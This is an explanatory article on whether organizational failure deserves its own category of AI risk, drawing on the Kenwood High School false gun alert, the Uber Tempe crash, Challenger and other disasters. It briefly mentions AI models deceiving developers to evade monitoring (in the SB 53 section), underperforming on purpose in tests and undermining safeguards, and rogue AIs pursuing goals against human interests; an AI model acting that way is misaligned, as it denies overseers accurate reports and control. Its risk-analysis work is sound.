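# Organizational failure as a category of AI risk

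## The three usual categories of AI risk and the gap between them

An organizational failure is a breakdown in how an organization divides authority, passes on information, checks its work or sets priorities, which allows harm to happen. In artificial intelligence (AI), the organization is either a developer, which builds an AI system, or a deployer, which uses it. Most lists of AI risks have no category for such failures and instead cover misuse, accident and structural risks. Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Accident risk is the risk that a system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended. Structural risk arises from incentives and surroundings that would remain even if any single actor behaved differently.

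When a manager ignores a warning or a team skips a check, the failure doesn't fit cleanly into any of the three usual categories. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat organizational failure as a separate pathway to catastrophe, alongside misaligned systems, harmful use and competitive deployment, and note that the four may have different causes and safeguards. One could also count organizational failure as a kind of accident or as structural risk, or replace the categories with a scale that runs from a faulty component to the structure of an industry.

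### What a list of risk sources is for

People who design a taxonomy, or scheme of categories, usually want categories that everyone applies in the same way, that do not overlap and that leave nothing out. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of factors in the response to cyberattacks, gives the periodic table as a model. A taxonomy of risks also influences which risks researchers work on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, groups risks by the factors that call for different countermeasures. It concentrates on misuse and misaligned systems, and sets structural risks aside because each of those often needs its own approach. The countermeasures it develops therefore do not cover risks classified as structural.

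*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how classifying an event can also trigger legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" must be reported within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if it involves a death, and fifteen days otherwise. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. That term covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has yet been harmed. Neither definition makes an ignored warning reportable in itself.

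*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a risk source as "an element that alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to ...". Hazards, such as high voltage or a dangerous pathogen, are risk sources with a harmful property of their own. Other sources have no such property but create risk through the way people and information are arranged. The paper's examples include "ambiguous decision authority", poor data and badly specified objectives. The phrase "in combination" is important for organizations because an unclear chain of command usually hurts nobody until something else goes wrong.

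The standard vocabulary therefore already counts organizational traits as risk sources, but its definition is broad enough to include almost anything, and being a risk source does not make something a category of risk. The leading companies also don't seem to look for such traits much. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many of their safety frameworks deal mainly with what models can do (help make weapons, speed up AI research) and what they tend to do (underperform on purpose in tests, undermine safeguards), with less systematic attention to the setting in which people use the models. Drawing on earlier work by Koessler and Schuett, they add that a taxonomy can reduce blind spots, but that without data behind it people may think it more complete than it is.

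### Misuse, accident and structure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave an early definition of accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge, for instance, when designers specify the wrong objective. Under this definition, the cause lies in the system's design. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the division of AI risks into misuse and accident as the prevailing approach and argued that it left out a great deal.

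Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the misuse and accident views both direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Remedies then focus on that step, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. Often the chain is much longer, with more places to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped bring on the war and widen it, although nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example shows what a structural cause would look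 like but proves little about how common such causes are.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the views with a counterfactual test, which asks whether the harm would still have happened if only one agent's behavior had been different. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse imagines changing the motives, incentives or access of a malicious individual, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both identify one agent who, by acting differently, "could significantly reduce the chances of harm". On the structural view, many situations contain no such agent, because the danger "would basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior". Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set the snow moving.

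Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective covers influence in two directions. AI can change the circumstances in which people make decisions. If it let one state track another's missile submarines, for example, the second state might feel pressed to escalate early in a crisis, even without any malfunction or misuse. Circumstances can also change how people build and use AI, as when competition leads them to accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Those who worry about misuse turn to experts in fields such as biotechnology, where useful research can also help attackers, and those who worry about accidents turn to machine learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted to involve social scientists and historians, and to seek remedies that shift many people's behavior together, through norms and institutions. They offered structure as a perspective to complement the other two, though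 later writers often list it as a third category.

Later schemes often define the third category more narrowly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) limits accidents to technical accidents, misuse to the direct misapplication of a system, and structural risk to the broader impact of AI on society and its institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Both schemes include AI's effects on its surroundings but omit how those surroundings affect the people who build it. The international report does mention pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, but it treats this as a difficulty in managing risks rather than as one of the risks. It also states that its categories are neither exhaustive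 nor mutually exclusive.

### Where an organization falls

On these narrow readings, an ignored warning fits none of the three categories, because it is not a technical fault, a misapplication of a system, or an effect of AI on society. The wider readings of 2019 leave a gap in scale instead. The accident view focuses on an engineer, while the structural view focuses on an industry or several rival states. A company or a school district falls between these in size.

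A false alarm at an American school illustrates this. On October 20, 2025, software from the security company Omnilert, which scans camera footage for guns, flagged a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The district's security department reviewed the alert and canceled it. The principal did not at first know it had been canceled, and a district spokesperson acknowledged that the police became involved as a result (Security Sales & Integration, *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*). Four teenagers allege that officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees and handcuffed them. They have sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Their complaint accuses the school officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in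 Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*).

Nobody misused the software. It made an error, which is enough for an accident on the usual definition, but the district had people to catch such errors, and they caught this one. Their decision then failed to reach another office, and the published accounts do not point to any pressure from competitors that would explain why. A single phone call would probably have kept the police away, so one agent could have reduced the risk, and the case is not structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Yet the obvious fix is a rule about who must be told of a cancellation before anyone calls the police, and a more careful engineer or principal would be a poor substitute for it.

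Whether a failure counts as an accident or as structural can depend on what counts as "one agent". Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples are individuals, but the test can also be applied to a whole organization. If the school district is the agent, a change in its behavior prevents the harm, and the failure belongs with accidents. If each employee is an agent, the failure can look structural, because in many organizations the risk remains after any one person is replaced. The successor inherits the same deadlines and the same gaps in what colleagues pass on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not specify whether the agent is a person or an organization. In discussing the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, they put career pressure inside the company and market pressure outside it under the same heading.

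The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), a national edition identical to the ISO vocabulary, separates an organization's internal context from its external context. The internal context includes governance, roles and accountabilities, information flows and culture, while the external context includes the competitive environment. By this distinction, organizational failure is a matter of internal context, and structural risk lies mostly outside. Applying this distinction to AI requires some caution, since ISO wrote the vocabulary for risks that organizations face, whereas the AI debate is largely about harms that organizations cause to other people.

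Other recent work in safety research identifies the same gap. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that warnings about AI have focused almost exclusively on how capable the systems might become, while the organizations building them may drift toward failure regardless of capability. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats organizational and social practices in AI development and deployment as hazards in their own right. Both works reason from past technological disasters, which are good evidence that organizations fail in recurring ways but weaker evidence of how often they do so with AI.

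### Four tests for a category

A gap in a taxonomy does not by itself justify a new category, since a better definition of an old one may close it. Four questions help to decide, for organizational failure or for any other candidate:

1. Does it have its own mechanism, a way of producing harm that the neighboring categories do not describe?
2. Does it have its own remedies?
3. Does it have its own responsible party?
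4. Can different people sort cases into it consistently?

Almost every serious accident has some disorganized management in the background, so an unclear line of authority counts as a mechanism only if it explains harm that the technical fault does not, as the uninformed principal does at Kenwood. Remedies matter because ISO lists removing the risk source among the ways to treat a risk. If the only useful responses to organizational failures turned out to be better models and more testing, the new category would add only a name to the accident category. ISO's term for the responsible party is the risk owner, which the Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines as the person or entity with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. A safety team that must answer for a product but cannot delay its release has accountability without that authority.

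Consistent sorting is the one test that researchers can put a number on. The usual measure for two people labeling the same cases is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 cases in 100 and chance alone would give 50, kappa is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure. By Krippendorff's convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

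In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children and checked agreement on a random sample of 150. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure, which puts the failure labels at the bottom of the range that supports only tentative conclusions. Agreement was lowest at contested borders, such as the one between breaking the norms of a setting and failing to comply with governance rules. That border is close to organizational failure, so anyone who proposes organizational failure as a category may face similar disagreement over labels.

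A second study, *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), reports a more encouraging kappa of 0.74 for experts who labeled 2,285 incidents by cause, domain and level of risk. But the experts were refining labels that a language model had proposed, which probably raised their agreement. The causal labels also offer only two kinds of cause, a human or an AI system, so the figure is no evidence either way about whether people could recognize an organizational failure.

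Overlapping categories are a problem when counting risks, because an incident that falls into more than one category makes the totals wrong. For this reason, Jiao and colleagues gave every incident one primary failure mode, choosing the most immediate mechanism when reports described several. They classified the Kenwood alarm as a general robustness and reliability failure, although they judged the model's error ordinary and attributed the severity of the incident to the escalation procedure. They also reported that there was no human confirmation step before the armed response, but according to the district, staff had checked the alert and canceled it. The totals count the incident as a model reliability failure and don't show the role of the escalation procedure.

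The same overlap may do no harm when people are planning remedies. Omnilert can improve the detector while the district rewrites its rules for calling the police, and each change lowers the chance of a repeat however the case is classified. Sidhu and colleagues similarly distinguish legal definitions, which need reconciling when they conflict because they fix obligations, from taxonomies, which can usefully coexist because they answer different questions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, hosts more than one taxonomy. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether incident categories can be both exclusive and complete without becoming too coarse to be informative. Overlap can still hurt planning when each party classifies the case as the other's failure. If the vendor sees only a procedural lapse at the school, and the school sees only a software fault, both may leave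 things as they are.

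## What counts as an organizational failure

The false alarm at Kenwood is a fairly clean case, because staff had already caught the software's error when communication broke down. In most accidents the technical and organizational causes are harder to pull apart. To separate them, a breakdown in authority, information, checks or priorities should count as an organizational failure only if it meets two further conditions:

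- The organization could have done better with what its own people knew or could readily have found out.
- The breakdown let through harm that a sounder arrangement would probably have stopped.

A weakness that has not yet let any harm through is a latent condition.

The condition about knowledge guards against hindsight, which can make almost any organization look careless. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, describes how US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas. After the leak, they returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. The plant had probably changed little between the two visits, apart from the accident.

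### Borders with other kinds of failure

A component fault is a defect in one part of a system. On the space shuttle mission STS-124, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules then read the same sensors differently. *Unsafe at any AUC* attributes such behavior to fairly simple physics. The fault would also have been an organizational failure if, for example, technicians had reported similar cracks before the flight and nobody had told its planners.

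To judge whether an individual's error reflects an organizational failure, it helps to ask whether a competent replacement with the same workload and instructions would eventually have made the same error. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, describes the crew as overworked, short-handed and under strong management pressure to meet a tight docking schedule at Dover. Leaving the doors open was an individual oversight, but a new crew working under the same conditions would have run much the same risk.

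Market pressure comes from outside the organization. Perrow reports rising accidents in petrochemical plants, apparently because companies hand the riskiest maintenance work to contractors with inexperienced and badly paid staff. He links such pressures to global competition and deregulation. A plant's decision not to train its own maintenance staff is an organizational failure if the plant could have trained them and stayed in business, but the risk is structural if any plant that did so would lose its customers to cheaper rivals. This boundary is the hardest to draw because outsiders can rarely tell how much choice a company had.

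Deliberate wrongdoing requires someone who intends the harm or sets out to deceive. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. *Unsafe at any AUC* attributes this to short-term incentives and a culture of rejecting bad news. If an employee had forged the test results to earn a bonus, that would have been fraud, though the bank might also have failed organizationally if its checks missed the forgery.

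The remaining distinction is between organizational failures and system accidents, in which faults interact in ways nobody foresaw. According to one influential theory, such accidents will happen even in well-run organizations.

### System accidents

Perrow developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail from time to time, so engineers add safeguards such as backup parts, buffers and alarms. Occasionally two or more small failures coincide in a way that designers didn't anticipate and training didn't cover. Together they can get past the safeguards and baffle the operators.

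The chance of this depends on how the parts interact. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls a linear system, a fault in the middle will not unexpectedly disturb something near the end. In a complex system, parts share connections and feed back into one another, and operators often have only indirect information about what is happening. If a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, trouble in either stage can cause puzzling symptoms in the other.

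How far a failure spreads depends on coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and there is little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when it fails the cause is usually understandable, even if nobody can stop the water. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that accidents in such systems are inevitable in the long run, however rare, so he calls them "normal".

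At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted. Three of them had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. According to Perrow, all of it might have melted if a newcomer had not worked out the problem about two hours into the accident.

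The fourth failure was in a newly installed safety device, which illustrates how adding safeguards can add risk. Each safeguard is another part that can break or interact with other parts. Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and argued that backups may do more harm than good. Reason adds that many layers of defense make a system hard to understand for the people running it, who end up mostly watching screens.

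Perrow thought better management could not entirely solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organization. A tightly coupled system requires central control, since there is no time to consult and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. But if the system is also complex, its operators need discretion, because only they are close enough to make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He saw no clear way to have both without redesigning the system and making it much less efficient.

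The theory is therefore partly a defense of managers, but Perrow applies it sparingly. He denies that the Challenger space shuttle explosion, the Bhopal gas leak or the Chernobyl reactor explosion were truly system accidents. He writes that designers, management and workers made large mistakes in each case, and that each accident was clearly avoidable. In *Normal Accidents*, an essay published in The Montreal Review after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, he repeated the point about Chernobyl and defined a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe". Three Mile Island hardly meets that standard. Perrow concedes that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he argues that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had.

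Perrow calls most of the other accidents "component failure accidents". This category is much broader than the component faults described above because his components include operators and procedures, so it includes much of what counts here as organizational failure. He considers these accidents preventable and far more common than system accidents.

Specialists sometimes disagree about whether a disaster was a system accident or the result of bad decisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses Chernobyl as an example of a system that failed although its parts worked as intended, and reports that investigators found no specific component failure or departure from procedure. That makes it look close to a system accident. In Reason's account it looks like a series of bad decisions, since the test plan required switching off the emergency cooling and operators later removed the reactor's remaining defenses.

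### Latent conditions

In a 1978 study, the sociologist Barry Turner argued that man-made disasters often "incubate" over long periods, which implies that an investigator should examine events from well before the first alarm. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, counter incubation by treating near misses as information about the system.

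Reason turned a similar idea into a method for analyzing accidents. He distinguishes active failures, which are front-line errors and violations with immediate effects, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions whose damage stays hidden until something triggers it. Latent failures were later called latent conditions, and Reason came to call the resulting disasters organizational accidents. He compares these hidden weaknesses to germs in a body that isn't yet ill. The more weaknesses a system has, the more likely it is that a local event will combine with them to get past all its defenses. Senior people have the most opportunity to introduce such weaknesses because their decisions affect more of the system.

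Reason also explains why sensible managers make such decisions. Money spent on production has fairly certain results, and good news about output arrives quickly. The main result of safety spending is that accidents don't happen, which is hard to notice, and evidence about safety may become compelling only after a major accident. Managers may then blame a bad safety record on careless operators and point to the safety devices they have already installed.

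Reason cites an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. Human performance problems made up 52% of the causes. Of these, 43% were deficient procedures or documentation and 16% were failures to follow procedures. Reason concludes that operators initiated only about 8% of all the root causes. The figure depends heavily on how the analysts labeled the events, since one analyst may blame a deficient procedure where another would blame a careless operator. It still suggests that retraining operators would address only a small part of the problem.

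Reason called his germ comparison far from a workable theory and said it would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. Perrow similarly complains that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody examines the plants that had both and suffered no accident. Anyone who wants to make organizational failure a category of AI risk would likewise need signs that are visible before an accident.

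### How organizations fail

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs) lists six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters: poor risk perception, bad incentives, constant rush, a culture that discourages bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and the habit of pushing responsibility down to operators and users. The belief about components mostly concerns system accidents, but an organization that relies on it will probably check the wrong things. The paper raises two more problems, untraceable decisions and checks done for show, when it discusses remedies.

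People often misjudge risk because of how they calculate it. Engineers may multiply the failure probabilities of separate parts, get a tiny number and stop worrying. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 occasions. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million occasions (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if a single decision, such as a budget cut, disables all three on one occasion in 1,000, the true risk is at least a thousand times higher than calculated.

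An organization can also misjudge a risk it is actively looking for. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites a machine learning model that allocated care to high-risk patients in the United States and used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model's developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but did not see that their choice of measure would introduce it.

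Incentives and haste tend to work together. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities related to a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well on a military tanker, but it did not tell pilots about important differences, and a series of fatal crashes followed. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the Scorpion is the only submarine covered by the Navy's hull-safety program to have been lost in an accident.

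Information can fail to reach the people who decide, or it can reach them and have no effect. Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers warned repeatedly that cold weather raised the risk of failure, but pressures at NASA and its contractor overrode their warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying habit the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. A better reporting channel would not have been enough, because the engineers had spoken up but lacked the power to stop the launch.

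Responsibility becomes untraceable when so many people contribute to a product that nobody can say who decided what. Version control software records every change to the code, but teams often record the reasons for changing a requirement haphazardly or not at all. People then tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

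Checks done for show are the most difficult mechanism for anyone proposing remedies, because they look like good practice from outside. A company can publish documentation for a model without having used that documentation in any decision about the model. It can also appoint an official critic, but experiments on team discussion have found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when the others regard the dissent as a formality. *Unsafe at any AUC* concludes that researchers have not yet settled the empirical question of whether documentation reduces risk.

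### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. It gives this sequence:

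| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar first detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, registers an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | The label changes to vehicle, again with no predicted movement |
| 3.9 | The software predicts that the "vehicle" will drive along the neighboring lane |
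| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label alternates several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle, at first with no predicted movement |
| 1.5 | The label changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The label returns to bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and the software registers an emergency but holds back braking |
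| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software begins a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel at 39 miles per hour |

According to the final report on the crash, the software registered an object 5.6 seconds before impact, never labeled it a pedestrian, and predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. In Rappler's account of the preliminary report, the software had spotted Herzberg nearly six seconds before impact, which could give the common but mistaken impression that it identified a person and did nothing. *Unsafe at any AUC* also wrongly calls Herzberg a bicyclist. She was on foot, and this matters because the "bicycle" label led the software to predict that she would travel along the next lane when she was walking across it.

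The software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions each time its label changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's training staff evidently knew about this hazard, because they taught operators to expect jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

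Two decisions limited the braking. First, Uber's software paused for one second whenever a situation required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The operator got no alert when the pause began. Second, if braking within that limit could not prevent a crash after the pause, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Police tests showed that the car could have braked about 30% harder than the limit on that road.

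The other decision was to have Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems used the same radar frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Here, as in Perrow's theory, adding a safeguard would have created new interactions. But after the crash, Uber's engineers solved the problem by working with Volvo to change the frequencies and set priorities between the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the rest. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British organization, the car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

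The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before. She told investigators that she had been checking the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

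Uber had reason to expect such lapses. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The group had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

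### Assigning the findings to levels

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed. The agency does not sort its findings by level, but most of them fit one fairly easily:

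| Finding | Level |
|---|---|
| The software kept changing its label for Herzberg and discarding her earlier positions | Component |
| The software made no allowance for jaywalkers, whom Uber trained operators to expect | Component and organization |
| Uber's braking rules ruled out hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash | Organization |
| Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it | Organization |
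| The operator watched her phone | Individual |
| Uber removed the second operator and rarely reviewed the camera footage | Organization |
| Uber had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager | Organization |
| Herzberg crossed in front of the car, away from a crosswalk | Individual |
| Arizona had no approval process for tests, and federal safety reports were voluntary | Structure |

The braking rules count as an organizational failure because the software followed them exactly. Uber chose which risk to accept when it set those rules, and it did not provide adequate backup. The table omits Uber's poor enforcement of its drug-testing policy. The NTSB treated that as a sign of weak safety culture but found no evidence that the operator was impaired, so the poor enforcement did not contribute to this harm.

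Arizona's rules count as structural because, as the NTSB noted, other developers could still test there as Uber had, even after the state suspended Uber. Competition is harder to classify. Uber said that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars, which suggests pressure to move fast. But Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two, which suggests that the market did not force Uber's decision. Still, one named rival is weak evidence, and the two companies may not have faced the same pressure.

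The crash was not a system accident in Perrow's sense. Several faults combined within seconds, but Uber already knew that jaywalking and inattentive operators were hazards. In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, refused to call the crash an accident at all because it was "predictable and avoidable".

The counterfactual test does not single out one cause, because several changes might each have saved Herzberg, including having an attentive operator or leaving Volvo's automatic braking on. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software also prevented the crash, by braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber's organizational decisions differ from the other causes because they affected several safeguards. They restricted the software's braking, turned off Volvo's and removed the second operator, leaving one person as the main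 defense. The NTSB considered the loss of the second operator more serious because Uber had already weakened the technical safeguards. A risk estimate that treated those safeguards as independent would have been wrong, because the same company controlled all of them.

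## The case for a separate category

Uber weakened three safeguards before the Tempe crash, and calling the result an accident does little to explain why. The main argument for giving such failures a category of their own comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They sort catastrophic risks into four categories:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm.
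- **AI race:** competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or give up control to them.
- **Organizational risks:** accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations developing them.
- **Rogue AIs:** systems more intelligent than people pursue goals that conflict with human interests.

The case for listing organizational risks separately rests on four premises. The first is that some catastrophes happen without malice or strong competition, and the second is that these have their own mechanisms. The third is that remedies aimed at organizations, such as appointing a chief risk officer, reduce the danger. The fourth, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave mostly implicit, is that people neglect dangers that have no category.

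### Pressure before Challenger

The paper's lead example, the Challenger disaster, poorly fits the premise about competition, which sounds like the safest of the four. The space shuttle exploded about 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely faded by then, and conclude that negligence can kill people even when an organization has no urgent need to beat a rival. Later in the same chapter, they blame a culture that valued keeping up the pace of launches over safety. Both statements can be true only if something other than competition set that pace.

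The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* devotes a chapter to the pace of shuttle flights. An early plan was for a mission every week, and in 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. Nine missions in 1985 had already strained the agency, and the commission doubted that it could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986. Spare parts were so short that technicians took 45 of Challenger's roughly 300 required parts from other shuttles. Many contract workers at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found erosion in an O-ring, the type of rubber seal that failed on Challenger.

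The commission also looked for outside pressure on the decision to launch that day and found none. Everyone who played a key role denied it under oath. But the commission did find that commitments to customers had put pressure on the overall schedule to fly often and on time, which "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

The House Committee on Science and Technology went further in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), finding that the drive for 24 flights a year directly contributed to unsafe launches. The committee accepted that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure, partly by treating "internationally competitive flight costs" as a near-term goal. It described NASA as trying to turn itself from a research agency into a "quasicompetitive business operation".

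The pressure on NASA was real and partly commercial, but it was weaker than the competition most companies face. The president had made the shuttle the main launcher for military and civil government missions, and NASA would presumably have survived a year with fewer flights. Challenger supports a narrower premise than the one Hendrycks and colleagues state. It shows that a catastrophe can happen without a strong rival, though NASA was still under pressure to produce.

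Chernobyl is similar. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a state-run project, free of international competition, where a badly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that the test took place at night because staff had postponed it for many hours so the reactor could keep supplying nearby factories, which were trying to meet end-of-quarter quotas. The Soviet leadership had also demanded faster construction of nuclear plants, and in its haste the industry ignored design flaws.

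A clearer example is the April 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute it to a procedural failure and poorly maintained safety systems. Nothing in their account suggests that haste or cost-cutting caused the lapse, although the laboratory operated amid Cold War rivalry. The premise is only that such catastrophes happen, so one good case is enough to support it.

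A harder problem is where the scheme puts corporate disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss three of them under "AI race":

- Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months to meet foreign competition, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions.
- Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people.
- Union Carbide's subsidiary in Bhopal, India, neglected maintenance and training as its profits fell, and a gas leak then killed thousands.

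The accounts of Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl, which the paper classifies as organizational failures, also include neglected equipment and poorly trained staff. The paper seems to separate these cases from Boeing and Bhopal by where the pressure came from, although much the same things went wrong inside the organizations. By that rule, the House committee's findings would move Challenger at least partly into the race category. If cases were sorted by what went wrong inside, Boeing and Bhopal would count as organizational failures too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives no clear rule for classifying a company that fails internally while competing hard, which is the situation most leading AI developers would be in.

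### Mechanisms inside the organization

Specific examples make it easier to judge whether organizational failure has its own mechanisms. Hendrycks and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because there are so many, and "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its safety work. Organizations can also have safeguards that offer little protection in practice. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, the US Air Force kept the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles set to eight zeros until 1977.

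One mechanism in the chapter is specific to AI. Developers often train a model to satisfy its users, which makes it less likely to produce toxic language. Because users also prefer clever assistants, the same training can make the model better at planning and writing code, and so more dangerous if misused. The company's safety measurements improve while the overall risk may rise. The organization has misjudged the effect of its own work, even though nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has misused the model. Other examples in the chapter are less distinctive. The flipped reward sign at OpenAI, for instance, was a coding mistake.

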